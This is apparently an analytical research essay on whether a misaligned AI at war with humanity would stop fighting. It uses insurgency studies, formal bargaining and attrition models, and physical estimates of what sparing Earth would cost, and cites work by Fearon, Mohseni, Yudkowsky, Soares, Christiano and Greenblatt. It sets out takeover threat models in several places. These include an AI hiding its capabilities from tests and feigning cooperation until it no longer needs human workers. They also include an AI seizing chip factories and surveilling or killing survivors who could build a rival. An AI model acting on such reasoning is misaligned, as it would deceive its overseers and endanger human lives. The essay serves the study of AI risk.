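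Large samples reduce this problem but don't remove it. Lyall and Wilson say that their 105 insurgencies from before 1900 are surely an undercount, especially if some groups and their societies were completely destroyed. They also include only conflicts with at least 100 casualties on each side, which excludes the most one-sided campaigns. People who gave in without fighting do not appear at all. Most of these missing cases were victories for the strong side, so the real success rate of nineteenth-century conquest was probably higher than 80 per cent.

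Some recent wars are missing too. Arreguin-Toft left out the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq because they had only just begun, and Lyall and Wilson excluded all conflicts still unresolved at the start of 2006. The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 would add another defeat for a highly mechanized foreign occupier whose opponents had a refuge across the border. This case fits Lyall and Wilson's account well, but adding it would barely change the percentages.

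### Which conditions need a public

These researchers used different samples and definitions, so comparing their numbers isn't enough to rank the causes, but regime type has the least support. How little the stronger side has at stake seems to matter only when the weaker side can hold out. Nineteenth-century empires had little at stake in many of their colonies, but they usually won before losses and expense became a problem. Guerrilla strategy helps the weaker side largely because it makes the war longer. Outside support had a strong effect both before and after 1917, presumably because it also helps insurgents last. Among the things the stronger side chooses, the aim is probably the most important, because an aim that depends on obedience can remain out of reach however many battles an army wins.

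Several of these conditions would also apply to an attacker without a public. Its resources would be limited, and it might need people's cooperation. It could also misjudge how much its opponents were willing to endure, and a rival could arm those opponents.

The limits Merom describes, by contrast, come from voters, as does much of the restraint that guerrillas rely on. An AI might hold back for its own reasons, but no electorate would force it to. It might also avoid the ignorance that Lyall and Wilson blame for modern defeats, if it could watch people through their phones and cameras instead of depending on what villagers told its soldiers.

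Under Mack's theory, an AI would have an empire's reasons to give up only if humans were too weak to threaten its existence but strong enough to make the war a long drain on its resources. If humans could threaten its existence, the war would be total for both sides, and the AI would have a strong reason to continue. If they couldn't, it might have little at stake, but it might also be able to defeat them quickly, as colonial armies usually defeated their opponents before 1914.

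## When a fighter with no public would stop: formal models

A fighter with no public can still compare a war with its other options and decide to stop. Formal models of war usually leave out the public and treat each side as a single decision-maker with a goal, a chance of winning and expected losses. That description may fit a misaligned AI better than it fitted France. The models help identify what would have to change before an AI stopped fighting, though they can't predict what it would do.

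### A monthly rule for stopping

A simple rule with invented numbers can serve as an illustration. An AI is at war with humans and reconsiders the war every month. Five quantities matter:

- p is the chance that it finishes the war in any given month (not the chance of winning the whole war).
- V is the value of victory.
- c is what a month of fighting costs in machines and energy.
- r is what the same forces would earn in a month on something else.
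- L is the loss the AI expects if it stops and the surviving humans later build a rival AI.

With a monthly chance of p, victory takes 1/p months on average. Fighting to the end therefore brings V and costs (c + r)/p, while stopping now costs L. If the AI doesn't discount the future, so that a gain next year counts as much as a gain today, it goes on fighting as long as

p(V + L) > c + r

Let p be 0.02, so that the war would last 50 months on average, and let V be 100 and c be 1. If the AI has nothing to fear from the survivors, L is zero and another month of war is worth 0.02 × 100 = 2. Subtracting c leaves 1, so the AI stops once r exceeds 1. Now let L be 400, because a rival built by the survivors could take everything the AI owns, not just what humans own today. Another month is then worth 0.02 × 500 = 10, and the AI stops only once r exceeds 9. Fear of that rival raises the threshold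 for r ninefold, even though p and c are unchanged.

If none of the numbers change, the calculation gives the same answer every month. An AI that was right to start the war will therefore stop only if the situation changes or it learns something.

For example, the AI might start out believing that the war is equally likely to be winnable, with a 4 per cent chance of victory each month, or hopeless. Its average estimate of the monthly chance of victory is then the same 2 per cent. After two years without victory, the chance that the war is winnable has dropped to about 27 per cent, and the monthly estimate to about 1.1 per cent. The AI now stops if r is above about 0.09 when L is zero, or above about 4.5 when L is 400. Sullivan's strong states likewise quit once they learned what the war would require of them.

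### When a better option is no reason to leave

The outside option r matters only if the war and the other aim compete for the same forces, as Hadrian's frontiers did. He could not raise and train new legions quickly, but an AI with robots that build more robots might not be short of forces for long. If it can build as much capacity for its other aim as it can use, without drawing on the war, moving forces from the war to that aim would add nothing. Then r is zero, however attractive the other aim is. In the example, the AI would keep fighting even with L at zero, since 2 is more than 1. If building the new capacity takes resources, r can't be higher than the value of those resources.

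So a misaligned AI that had found something better to do would leave humans alone only if it was short of something that both activities needed. Such a shortage is most likely early on, when the AI has few machines and could use each one to help build more. But humans are also most dangerous to it then, so L may be at its highest.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) reach a similar result with a more general model. They divide the universe into regions and give an agent a common pool of resources to use in them. Its actions in a region can take resources from the pool or add to it. The agent scores the final state of every region, adds up the scores and picks the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if every possible state of that region gets the same score.

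Humans live in one of the regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything it borrows from the pool and brings in something extra, as solar panels do once they have repaid the energy that went into making them. Say that the agent can carry out a cheap lunch in the human region with resources that its other plans leave idle. Let u be the best score it can reach elsewhere without the human region's resources, and u′ a score it can reach with them. Let Δ be the most it cares about the human region, meaning the difference between that region's best and worst scores. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan takes resources from the humans if

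u′ − u > Δ

If those resources would raise the score elsewhere from 1,000 to 1,050, an agent that values the human region at only 20 points will take them. The agent leaves the region alone only if it would lose more than it gained by stripping it, or if it cares enough about what is there.

Even if the agent cares about a region, that may not help the people there, because it may care about the wrong things. In a toy version of the model, each region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent likes ones, and it can burn a digit for energy or spend energy to turn a zero into a one. In a region it doesn't care about, it burns all the digits or all but one, provided there are enough zeros to improve elsewhere. In a region it does care about, it leaves at most one zero, so people who wanted to keep their zeros would lose out in both cases.

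Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model against the argument that a powerful AI would ignore humans because space holds far more energy than Earth. In the model, the agent can take both. This is the case of r = 0 again, but the model partly assumes it. Only the final state of the universe counts, so the agent loses nothing by waiting, and machines it uses in a war can do everything else afterwards. An AI racing a rival would be set back by waiting. The agent also knows the outcome of every plan in advance, so it never has to find out how hard humans will resist.

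Other researchers doubt that such results reveal much about real systems. Thorstad examines this theorem and several others in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that the idea may be of limited use for prediction, partly because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring.

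### Outlasting the other side

A war can also end because the other side gives up, so p depends partly on what the opponent decides. In the 1970s the biologist John Maynard Smith modelled contests in which animals compete by waiting. In his model, called the war of attrition, both sides' losses grow until one quits and the other takes the prize. Neither can safely plan to quit on a fixed date, because an opponent who guessed the date would wait one day longer.

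If the prize is worth 50 to each side and each loses 1 per month of fighting, the model has a solution in which each side quits at random, with a chance of about 2 per cent a month. Staying another month then gains the opponent 0.02 × 50 = 1 on average, which equals what it loses by fighting that month, so it does equally well by staying or quitting. The contest lasts about 25 months on average, by which time the two sides have together lost 50, the full value of the prize.

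The solution is different if one side expects that losing would mean death. Humans who expect this will not quit, and an AI that knows this can win only by force. If force is unlikely to work, the AI does best to stop at once, since waiting won't make the humans surrender. The AI could also give humans a reason to quit by offering terms they can live with. Their refusal to quit therefore protects them only if the AI is unlikely to defeat them and has no such terms to offer.

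### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

In a war of attrition, one side gets the whole prize. But opponents can often divide the prize instead, and both would then avoid the losses of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fight anyway. He imagined two people bargaining over 100 dollars. They can agree on a split, or each can pay 20 dollars to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 30 dollars.

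The same reasoning applies to an AI and humans. Let q be the AI's chance of winning the whole war, and let a and b be what the war would cost the AI and the humans, as shares of what is at stake. Both sides prefer peace to war if the AI's share is between

q − a and q + b

If the AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning and the war would cost it 5 per cent of the stake, it will accept any settlement that gives it at least 85 per cent, so humans can keep at most 15 per cent. As its chance of winning approaches certainty, the most they can keep approaches *a*, the damage they can do to it.

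Fearon gives two main reasons why such deals fail. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to lie about them. If both people in the example are sure they would win, each expects 80 dollars from fighting, and no split of the 100 dollars can satisfy both. They can't settle this by talking, because a weak side gains by looking strong and a strong side may lose its advantage by revealing its plans. Fighting provides evidence of each side's strength that talking could not, which is why a war can end in a deal that was available at the start. A side may even fight on to show that it is hard to subdue, and Fearon mentions the Finns and the Chechens, who fought much larger opponents.

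The other reason is the commitment problem. In a simple example, humans and an AI divide resources worth 100 a year for ten years. A war costs each side 20, and the winner takes all the remaining resources. Humans have a 50 per cent chance of winning now but only 10 per cent from next year on. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = 480 to them. If they wait, the AI can give them at most this year's 100. After that, it only has to offer what they could expect from a war, 0.1 × 900 − 20 = 70. Waiting is therefore worth at most 170, so the humans attack. An equal split for all ten years would give each side 500, more than either expects from the war, but the humans can't trust the AI to keep to it once it is stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if nobody would ever attack it.

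In the stopping rule, L is above zero because humans can't bind themselves never to build a rival. If they could, L would fall to zero and the AI would stop for an r of just over 1 instead of 9. The AI might reduce L on its own by seizing the chip factories and watching the laboratories, which could also end the war.

Control of the planet may seem impossible to share. Fearon considers indivisible stakes a possible cause of war but doubts they matter much, because side payments can usually compensate whoever gets less. Powell (2006) argues that they are another commitment problem. Even if only one side can rule, the other could accept compensation if it trusted the ruler to keep paying.

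An advantage in striking first makes a stable peace harder still. Suppose the AI wins 80 per cent of the time if it attacks first and 50 per cent if humans do. A peaceful split can keep both sides from attacking only if that 30-point gap is smaller than their combined losses from war. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar problem in a game where humans choose between trusting an AI and trying to shut it down. Even if humans trust it, the AI cooperates only when fighting would leave it worse off, and it has more reason to fight if it expects them to attack. Humans who prepare to shut down an AI that would otherwise have left them alone may therefore give it a reason to fight.

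These models explain how war is possible better than they predict when it will happen. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining any single war is a bit like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Whether humans could make a settlement pay

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's account to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He expects both of Fearon's problems, information and commitment, to be unusually severe. Nobody can convert an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war between AI and humans to learn from. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools, and so see no need to bargain with them. AI abilities may improve suddenly, which makes today's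 terms hard to trust. Some deals would themselves shift the balance of power, since an AI would become weaker by accepting an off switch, and humans would become relatively weaker by letting an AI improve itself.

Goldstein also argues that a war between humans and an AI, once begun, may be harder to limit than a war between humans. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each side has its own to lose. An AI may have neither, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Without limits that apply to both sides, each may fight without restraint because it expects the other to. He suggests creating some symmetry, for instance by giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica.

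His analysis depends on the two sides being roughly equal in power. He writes that models of strategic conflict have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the losses from conflict shrink as one side becomes much stronger. But people most want to know whether an AI would leave them alone when it is much stronger than they are.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, examines what happens as that gap widens. He asks when an AI that doesn't care about humans would still leave them as well off as they were before AI. Let x be the share of all resources that humans need for this. Let d be the share of the AI's output that depends on human cooperation, and g the share that humans could destroy if bargaining failed. A deal is possible only if

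x < d + g

Suppose AI technology makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only 10 per cent of them under the formula Mohseni uses in his calculations. An AI that would lose 20 per cent of its output without human workers, and another 5 per cent in a war, might agree to leave people that share. Once robots have replaced the workers, the first loss, d, falls to zero. The AI would then leave humans at most 5 per cent, which is less than they need, so there would be no deal.

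The remaining 5 per cent may not last either. If humans can destroy 5 units of output, that is half the output of an AI economy producing 10 units, but only 0.5 per cent of one producing 1,000. Better technology also reduces the share of output that humans need, so the AI's incentive to settle depends on whether that share falls faster than the share they can destroy. Mohseni accepts that growth makes people easier to support, but only up to a point, because they will always need some land, food and energy. Bare survival takes less than a pre-AI standard of living, so the AI could still benefit from a settlement that provided only bare survival after it no longer benefited from a comfortable one.

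He assumes, without proving it, that AI will become independent of humans and that the damage humans can do will shrink relative to the AI's output. If either assumption is wrong, humans might keep their bargaining power. He also grants that an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything from humans could leave them alone without a deal. Whether it would want their resources depends on its goals, particularly on whether those goals can be fully satisfied.

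Humans would have to use their bargaining power before they lost it. Mohseni recommends binding AI systems to future terms while people can still halt their development. But if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-meaning one that wanted to continue would have a reason to hide its abilities. People might then be unable to tell from tests when they were about to lose their bargaining power.

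### What an AI might have in place of a public

Fearon mentions that leaders can gain from wars while their soldiers and citizens bear the losses, but he leaves this out of his model. A single AI would bear its own losses, so it might stop sooner than the Politburo, which could hide its soldiers' deaths for years. But an AI that can restore a destroyed copy from a backup loses only the hardware and some time, and human deaths don't count as a loss to it unless it cares about humans.

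Until machines can run the power stations and chip factories, the AI needs people to do it. Those people could refuse, as French conscripts did in 1961, which gives them a power like the public's power to withhold soldiers and money. Mohseni shows why this may not be enough. If the AI can buy the same help from several groups, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Only a group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere has real bargaining power, and it may use that power for itself rather than for everybody else. A shortage of computing power also limits the AI, but it only raises r, because computers can't refuse to work.

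Copies with identical goals would not desert, but AIs with different goals might. Goldstein applies the same analysis to a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical agents and a union of different AIs, because he thinks the structure of the conflict matters more than the structure of the agents. For the decision to stop, however, the difference could be large. Take the example with L at 400 and divide the AI into ten equal systems that each care only about their own tenth of the gains. Each one adds 0.002 to the monthly chance of victory and would receive 50, so fighting brings it 0.1 a month. Its share of the direct cost is also 0.1. It breaks even when r is zero and would rather leave the war to the others if r is any higher. The single AI would have fought on until r reached 9. The ten systems would therefore need some way to force one another to take part, as states do with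 taxes and conscription. (They would need it less if each could keep whatever it captured.)

Even without elections, the mix of AI systems in use can change. Mohseni considers AI variants that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. If some leave humans 10 per cent and others leave them nothing, the second kind spreads unless punishment takes at least 10 per cent of its resources on average. Catching half of them and taking 15 per cent of what they have would not be enough, because the average loss would be only 7.5 per cent. The same process might also favour peace, because variants that stayed out of a war that used up a lot of resources would keep more than those that fought it, and could multiply faster.

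A public can also stop a government from retreating, and an AI might create a similar obstacle for itself. If it built sub-agents whose only goal was to win the war, those sub-agents might resist a withdrawal, as the settlers in Algeria did. It might also deliberately limit its own ability to retreat in order to get better terms. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes agents that restrict their own future choices in a way others can verify, for instance by handing their remaining decisions to a successor. An AI could hand the war to a successor that was unable to retreat, much as a president stakes his country's honour on a promise. If humans also set up automatic retaliation, the two sides could end up in a war that neither wanted. An AI could use the same method to make a promise of peace believable, but only if humans could check what the successor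 would do.

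## What it would cost an AI to leave humans alone: physical estimates

Whether an AI would fight for Earth depends partly on what Earth is worth to it. Rough estimates only partly support the common argument that an AI would leave humans alone because space has more to offer. According to this argument, the asteroids hold plenty of metal, the Sun gives off far more energy than reaches the ground, and no one in space would attack the AI's machines. Earth would be a poor colony by comparison, because it is small, heavily populated and easy to do without.

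### Earth's share of the sunlight

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson. To keep Earth habitable, it would have to let some light through. Sunlight spreads out evenly over an imaginary sphere around the Sun, and Earth catches one small disc of it. If R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, the disc has an area of πR² and the sphere an area of 4πd². Earth's share of the light is therefore

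πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

Earth's radius, R, is about 6,400 kilometres, and its distance from the Sun, d, is about 150 million kilometres, so R / 2d is about 1 in 47,000. Its square is about 1 in 2.2 billion.

That is the least the AI would have to give up. Because the Sun is a wide disc, collectors close to it would have to leave a larger gap to avoid dimming Earth. At Mercury's distance, the gap would have to be roughly 860,000 kilometres across, and about 14 millionths of the Sun's light would pass through it. Most of that light would miss Earth, but the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out.

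Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, uses the same figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* to argue that humans should not expect an AI to spare them anything. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with about 170 billion dollars. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, applied to that fortune, would be 77 dollars. Arnault could easily spare 77 dollars, but he doesn't send it to everyone who wants it, because the fact that a sum is small doesn't give him a reason to pay it.

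Yudkowsky adds that an AI with a reason to leave humans alone could do so even in a small solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Even if crops turn only 1 per cent of the light into food, feeding everyone takes less than a thousandth of Earth's sunlight.

He also doubts that people could buy their sunlight by working for the AI. Trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay. If an AI could produce more with Earth's sunlight than humans could, it would gain by taking that sunlight.

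The AI could also mine both Earth and the asteroids, so it wouldn't have to choose between Earth and space. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Humans already have plenty of land but still clear the forests where chimpanzees live, because they can use both. Leaving humans alone would require the AI to give up a small amount of the resources it could otherwise use.

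Space is so large that an AI would give up little by leaving Earth alone. It would still need some reason to do so, though a slight one might be enough.

### Why an AI would start on Earth

An AI that planned to move into space would still begin on Earth, because its computers, factories, power stations and launch sites would be there. Its early growth would therefore take place among people and could kill them even if the AI never attacked them.

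Waste heat shows how. Nearly all the power that industry uses ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the Sun. Suppose that the AI's industry starts at humanity's present level and doubles every year. After ten years its heat would warm the planet by about 12 degrees Celsius, and after twelve and a half years it would match the Sun's heating and warm the planet by about 55 degrees. (A hot body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so doubling the heat raises the absolute temperature by 19 per cent. The calculation leaves out changes in clouds, ice and water vapour.)

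Loss of sunlight would probably come later. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, worked out in 2013 how self-copying machines could take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors. In their design this would take 31 years, but the machines would move most of the material in the last four, so Earth would get nearly normal sunlight until close to the end.

Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, says an AI would also have reason to start with Earth because plants and animals are fuel. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of living things yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning all life on Earth would give the AI about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Christiano, replying to Soares, called this a rounding error. He thought by-products of rapid industrial growth were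 a much more plausible danger to people than a Dyson sphere.

Heat would also be a problem for the AI, since its computers and factories need cooling. An AI that kept growing would eventually have to move its heavy industry into space, so the people who expect it to leave are partly right. But machines can tolerate more warming than people and crops can, so the planet might already be uninhabitable for humans by the time overheating forced the AI out.

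### The price of a month's delay

To spare people, the AI would have to grow more slowly on Earth for a while, or build shelters and move everyone into them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks the AI would mainly lose time. He estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that it would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

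Christiano had earlier guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Protecting the natural environment as well would take a larger share of the AI's resources, but Greenblatt still expects it to stay below a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs would take the smallest share, about a trillionth. Many people would regard that as death, and Greenblatt does too if the person would object even after thinking it over.

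Astronomy offers a way to check the billionth. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so every year more galaxies move permanently out of reach of anything sent from Earth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach. Their number falls by about one part in 5 billion a year, which he puts at three galaxies. A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion, or a quarter of a galaxy. The AI would have to wait about five years to lose a billionth, so the loss from a month's delay is well below Greenblatt's estimate.

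Ord finds that a delay loses nearly the same proportion of the reachable galaxies for spacecraft at any speed between 2 and 100 per cent of the speed of light. He assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. The proportion would, by coincidence, be similar if the AI never left the solar system. The Sun will shine for about 5 billion more years, so starting to collect its light a year later would also lose about one part in 5 billion.

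In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that humanity need not rush into space, because the relative loss from delay is what matters. He estimates that waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by just one part in 5 billion. An AI that planned for the very long term could reason in the same way.

If an impatient AI valued everything 1 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of what it gained by about one part in 1,200, which is 50 million times the loss for a patient AI. Greenblatt points out that impatience also benefits humans, because a takeover takes time, so an impatient AI has less to gain from it and more reason to accept a deal.

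An AI could lose even more by leaving humans alone if it is competing with other AIs. If two equal AIs have industries that double in size every month, and one stops for a month to build shelters, its rival grows to twice its size and its share of their combined industry falls from a half to a third. If both pause for the month, they lose almost nothing. Christiano considered this kind of conflict between AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

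### A billionth is still many galaxies

Critics of Greenblatt's estimate object that a billionth of the reachable universe is still enormous. It is about 20 galaxies, and a month's delay would lose the AI billions of stars.

The rule that Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved doesn't depend on what the agent already owns. If the AI would rather have a quarter of a galaxy than eight billion living people, owning billions of other galaxies doesn't change that preference.

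A reader's comment on Greenblatt's post describes an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 point and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Eight billion lives are then worth 8 million stars. If delaying its expansion loses the AI three galaxies a year, with 100 billion stars in each, it loses that many stars in about 14 minutes. The commenter expected such an AI to slow its expansion to keep people alive, but with these numbers it would accept a delay of only about 14 minutes to save humanity, far less than a month.

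Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of concern. An AI might set aside a small share of whatever it owns for humans. Or it might be unwilling to kill existing people for gain, as most humans would refuse to wipe out an inhabited planet in return for an extra galaxy. An AI with either attitude would be willing to give up a billionth of its resources to spare humans. Physical estimates can't show whether an AI would have such an attitude, because that depends on its goals.

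### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, the chance of human extinction is about 25 per cent, and that about half of all living people would die on average. He attributes this danger to three causes.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
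| The takeover itself, if expansion does not kill everyone | No separate figure; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The average share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 per cent.

The figures for industrial expansion depend mostly on guesses about motives. Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep humans alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight reason isn't enough, for instance because AIs are racing each other. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of about 70 per cent that the AI has such a reason and that it protects people. He then adjusts for AIs that care a good deal more or don't want to expand quickly. A commenter who accepted the outline of the argument put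 the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using 15 per cent instead of 85 lowers the 70 per cent to 12, even though sparing people would take the same physical resources.

Greenblatt calls the post low-effort notes, and he has changed his estimates over time. In the discussion of Soares's post, he once put the chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, and later cut this to about 20 per cent. He became more pessimistic again after publishing the 2025 estimate, and in the comments he put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35 per cent, and the chance of something like extinction at perhaps 25 per cent. It isn't clear whether the 25 per cent covers expansion alone, which would be a rise from 15 per cent, or all causes, which would be no change.

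Another commenter thought that partial outcomes were unlikely. People would fight back when they saw the oceans heating up, so an AI that had meant only to build factories would soon be at war. It would then either lose or kill nearly everyone. On this view, about 89 per cent of people would die on average after a takeover. The two estimates differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about whether people could still resist by the time the damage became obvious.

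### Governing people, removing them and ignoring them

Governing people takes much more resources than most other ways of dealing with them, so the withdrawals from Algeria and Afghanistan can mislead us about the resources an AI would use on humans. A government must guard roads, collect taxes, find officials and keep them loyal. It must do this for as long as it rules, and it needs more resources when people refuse to cooperate.

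An AI would have to govern people only if it wanted something from them, such as their labour. If it merely wanted to keep them from interfering, it could guard them. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post suggested assigning several superintelligent AI police to every human, and argued that, at least for an advanced AI society, the police would use little compared with what it takes to keep the humans alive. Suppose the guards for each person need 1,000 watts, ten times what a human body uses. Guarding eight billion people would then take 8 trillion watts, about 40 per cent of all the power humanity now uses. An AI that still relied on Earth's power grid could hardly spare that much, but it would be only about two parts in 100 trillion of the power available to an AI that had captured the Sun's output.

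Removing people would take a large effort, but only once. According to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a participant in a forecasting tournament on existential risks said that perhaps the most common argument there against extinction by AI was the difficulty of killing nearly everyone. Humans live almost everywhere and have survived every disaster so far, and many would probably survive a nuclear war. However, an AI could secure its control without finding the last survivors. A few thousand people in remote valleys couldn't retake the power stations, and the AI's industry might later destroy the valleys.

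At first, the AI could ignore people without giving anything up. It would build where it liked, regardless of what happened to them. But the people in the way of its factories would lose their homes, and in time the heat might reach everyone else. To survive on a planet with a growing AI, humans would need it to restrain itself on their behalf. That restraint would cause the month of delay that Greenblatt estimates.

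| What the AI does | What it mainly pays | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Governs them | Guards and officials for as long as it rules | They live under its orders |
| Removes them | One large effort, with a risk of failure | Most or all of them die |
| Ignores them | Nothing at first, then the cost of any resistance | They live until its industry destroys their surroundings |
| Spares them | A delay in its expansion, and some protection against them | They live where it lets them |

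An AI that lost interest in ruling humans could therefore still kill them, by building over the places they need to live.

### When resistance would be expensive

Human resistance would set the AI back most while it still needed human workers, who could refuse to serve it. Saboteurs could also destroy machines it couldn't replace. A chip factory depends on thousands of suppliers, so the AI would need cooperation from much of the world economy, not just a few engineers.

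This protection would shrink as robots took over the work. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs no smarter than humans could eventually win, because they could quickly rival humanity in numbers and resources. From then on, a strike or an act of sabotage would reduce the AI's output without threatening to stop it.

An AI has the most reason to kill people when they can do the most damage. Christiano thought that weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover, either to carry out threats or because they could find no other way to make humans harmless. A very powerful AI would gain almost nothing by killing them. Greenblatt likewise expects more deaths if the AIs are less powerful, but he notes that a weak AI may also need human allies for a time, and killing large numbers of people would make those allies harder to keep.

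Resistance probably could not wear an AI down as it wore down France. By Ord's figures, a patient AI that fought humans for a hundred years would lose about one part in 50 million of what it could eventually reach. A one-in-a-million risk of total defeat would matter as much to it as 5,000 years of delay. People who wanted such an AI to stop fighting would therefore do better to threaten its survival than to slow it down. But the threat would also give it a strong reason to get rid of them, unless it could remove the danger by ending the fight.

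### Survivors who could build a rival

Soares argues that an AI would have a reason to kill humans even if it had no use for their sunlight, because a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks the AI would find it easier to remove humans than to protect everything it owned against an unknown future rival, or to watch clever people who would keep trying to get around its surveillance.

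The threat of humans building a rival AI could easily outweigh the delay. Suppose that sparing people adds a one-in-a-billion chance that a rival AI takes everything. A patient AI would expect to lose 60 times as much from that chance as from the month's delay. Greenblatt's estimate of well under a billionth therefore covers only the loss from slower growth. The total loss stays that low only if the AI can keep humans from building a dangerous rival.

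Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep its chance of serious trouble from humans much lower than one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. This is plausible because an AI that had captured 1 per cent of the Sun's output would have about 200 billion times the power that humanity uses now, so a rival built by survivors on Earth would start far behind. But the rival might not have to catch up if it could seize the AI's computers. Soares and Christiano also disagree about how reliable surveillance can be against opponents who are trying to defeat it, and nobody has experience of a contest between such unequal minds.

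If Christiano is right, the danger from a rival is greatest early on and nearly disappears once the AI has a large industry in space. But attacking humans early is also risky, because they would still be running the AI's power stations. A patient AI could avoid both dangers by cooperating until it no longer needed human workers, while taking control of the chip factories and laboratories that a rival would need. To outside observers, it might look the same as an AI with no interest in fighting.

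## Which goals would let an AI stop: arguments from motivation

Whether an AI would accept a month's delay for the sake of humans depends on what it wants. It might stop fighting, or never start, if it could get enough without winning, if it disliked conflict, or if it cared a little about the people on the other side. Nobody knows which goals a very capable AI would have, but we can work out how each kind of goal would affect whether it fights or stops.

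### Goals that can be satisfied

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans shouldn't count on an AI having only satiable goals. Their example of a satiable goal is getting oxygen. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone stockpiles oxygen at home. Someone who also wants to improve the world, however, will always have a use for more resources. Likewise, an AI might meet ninety-nine of its hundred goals with the output of one nuclear power plant and still want the rest of the universe for the hundredth.

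They expect an AI's goals to be many and messy, which makes it more likely that at least one is hard to satisfy. If each of a hundred independent goals has a 95 per cent chance of being satiable, the chance that all of them are satiable is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. But the same training would produce all hundred goals, so they might not be independent. If it produced only goals about the task at hand, they could all be satiable. Yudkowsky expects otherwise, because a goal with limits on space, time and effort is more complicated than one without them. Only experiments could settle this claim about how training works.

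An AI may not think one unsatisfied goal is worth a war. Suppose it values everything it could have at 100 points. It already gets 99 from goals that humans let it satisfy, and it could get the last one only through a takeover. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it fights only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent. Such an AI would take whatever it could get without risk but would rarely gamble. Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly concerned with an AI so strong that it would be almost certain to win, and a single point could be enough reason for that AI to fight.

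The AI also has to expect to keep the 99 points. If it sees a 10 per cent chance that humans will shut it down or build a rival that takes everything, peace is worth only 0.9 × 99, or about 89 points. It will then fight if its chance of winning is above about 89 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Soares make two further arguments about safety of this kind. An AI that wanted only to paint one car red could still use extra energy to make sure the car really was red. It could also build defences so that nobody could ever paint the car blue, and prepare for aliens who might arrive millions of years from now. These are good reasons to expect a satisfied AI to go on using resources, but weaker reasons to expect it to attack anyone. An AI with a one-in-a-million doubt about the colour would be foolish to start a war that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the car. And an AI that wanted the car to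 be red only until Friday would have no reason to defend it after that.

An AI with the goal of protecting a car could still kill people who posed no threat to the car, by building its defences where they lived. An AI that can be satisfied may also need a lot before it is. If it needed a single solar system, it would probably use ours.

### How much the AI gains by winning everything

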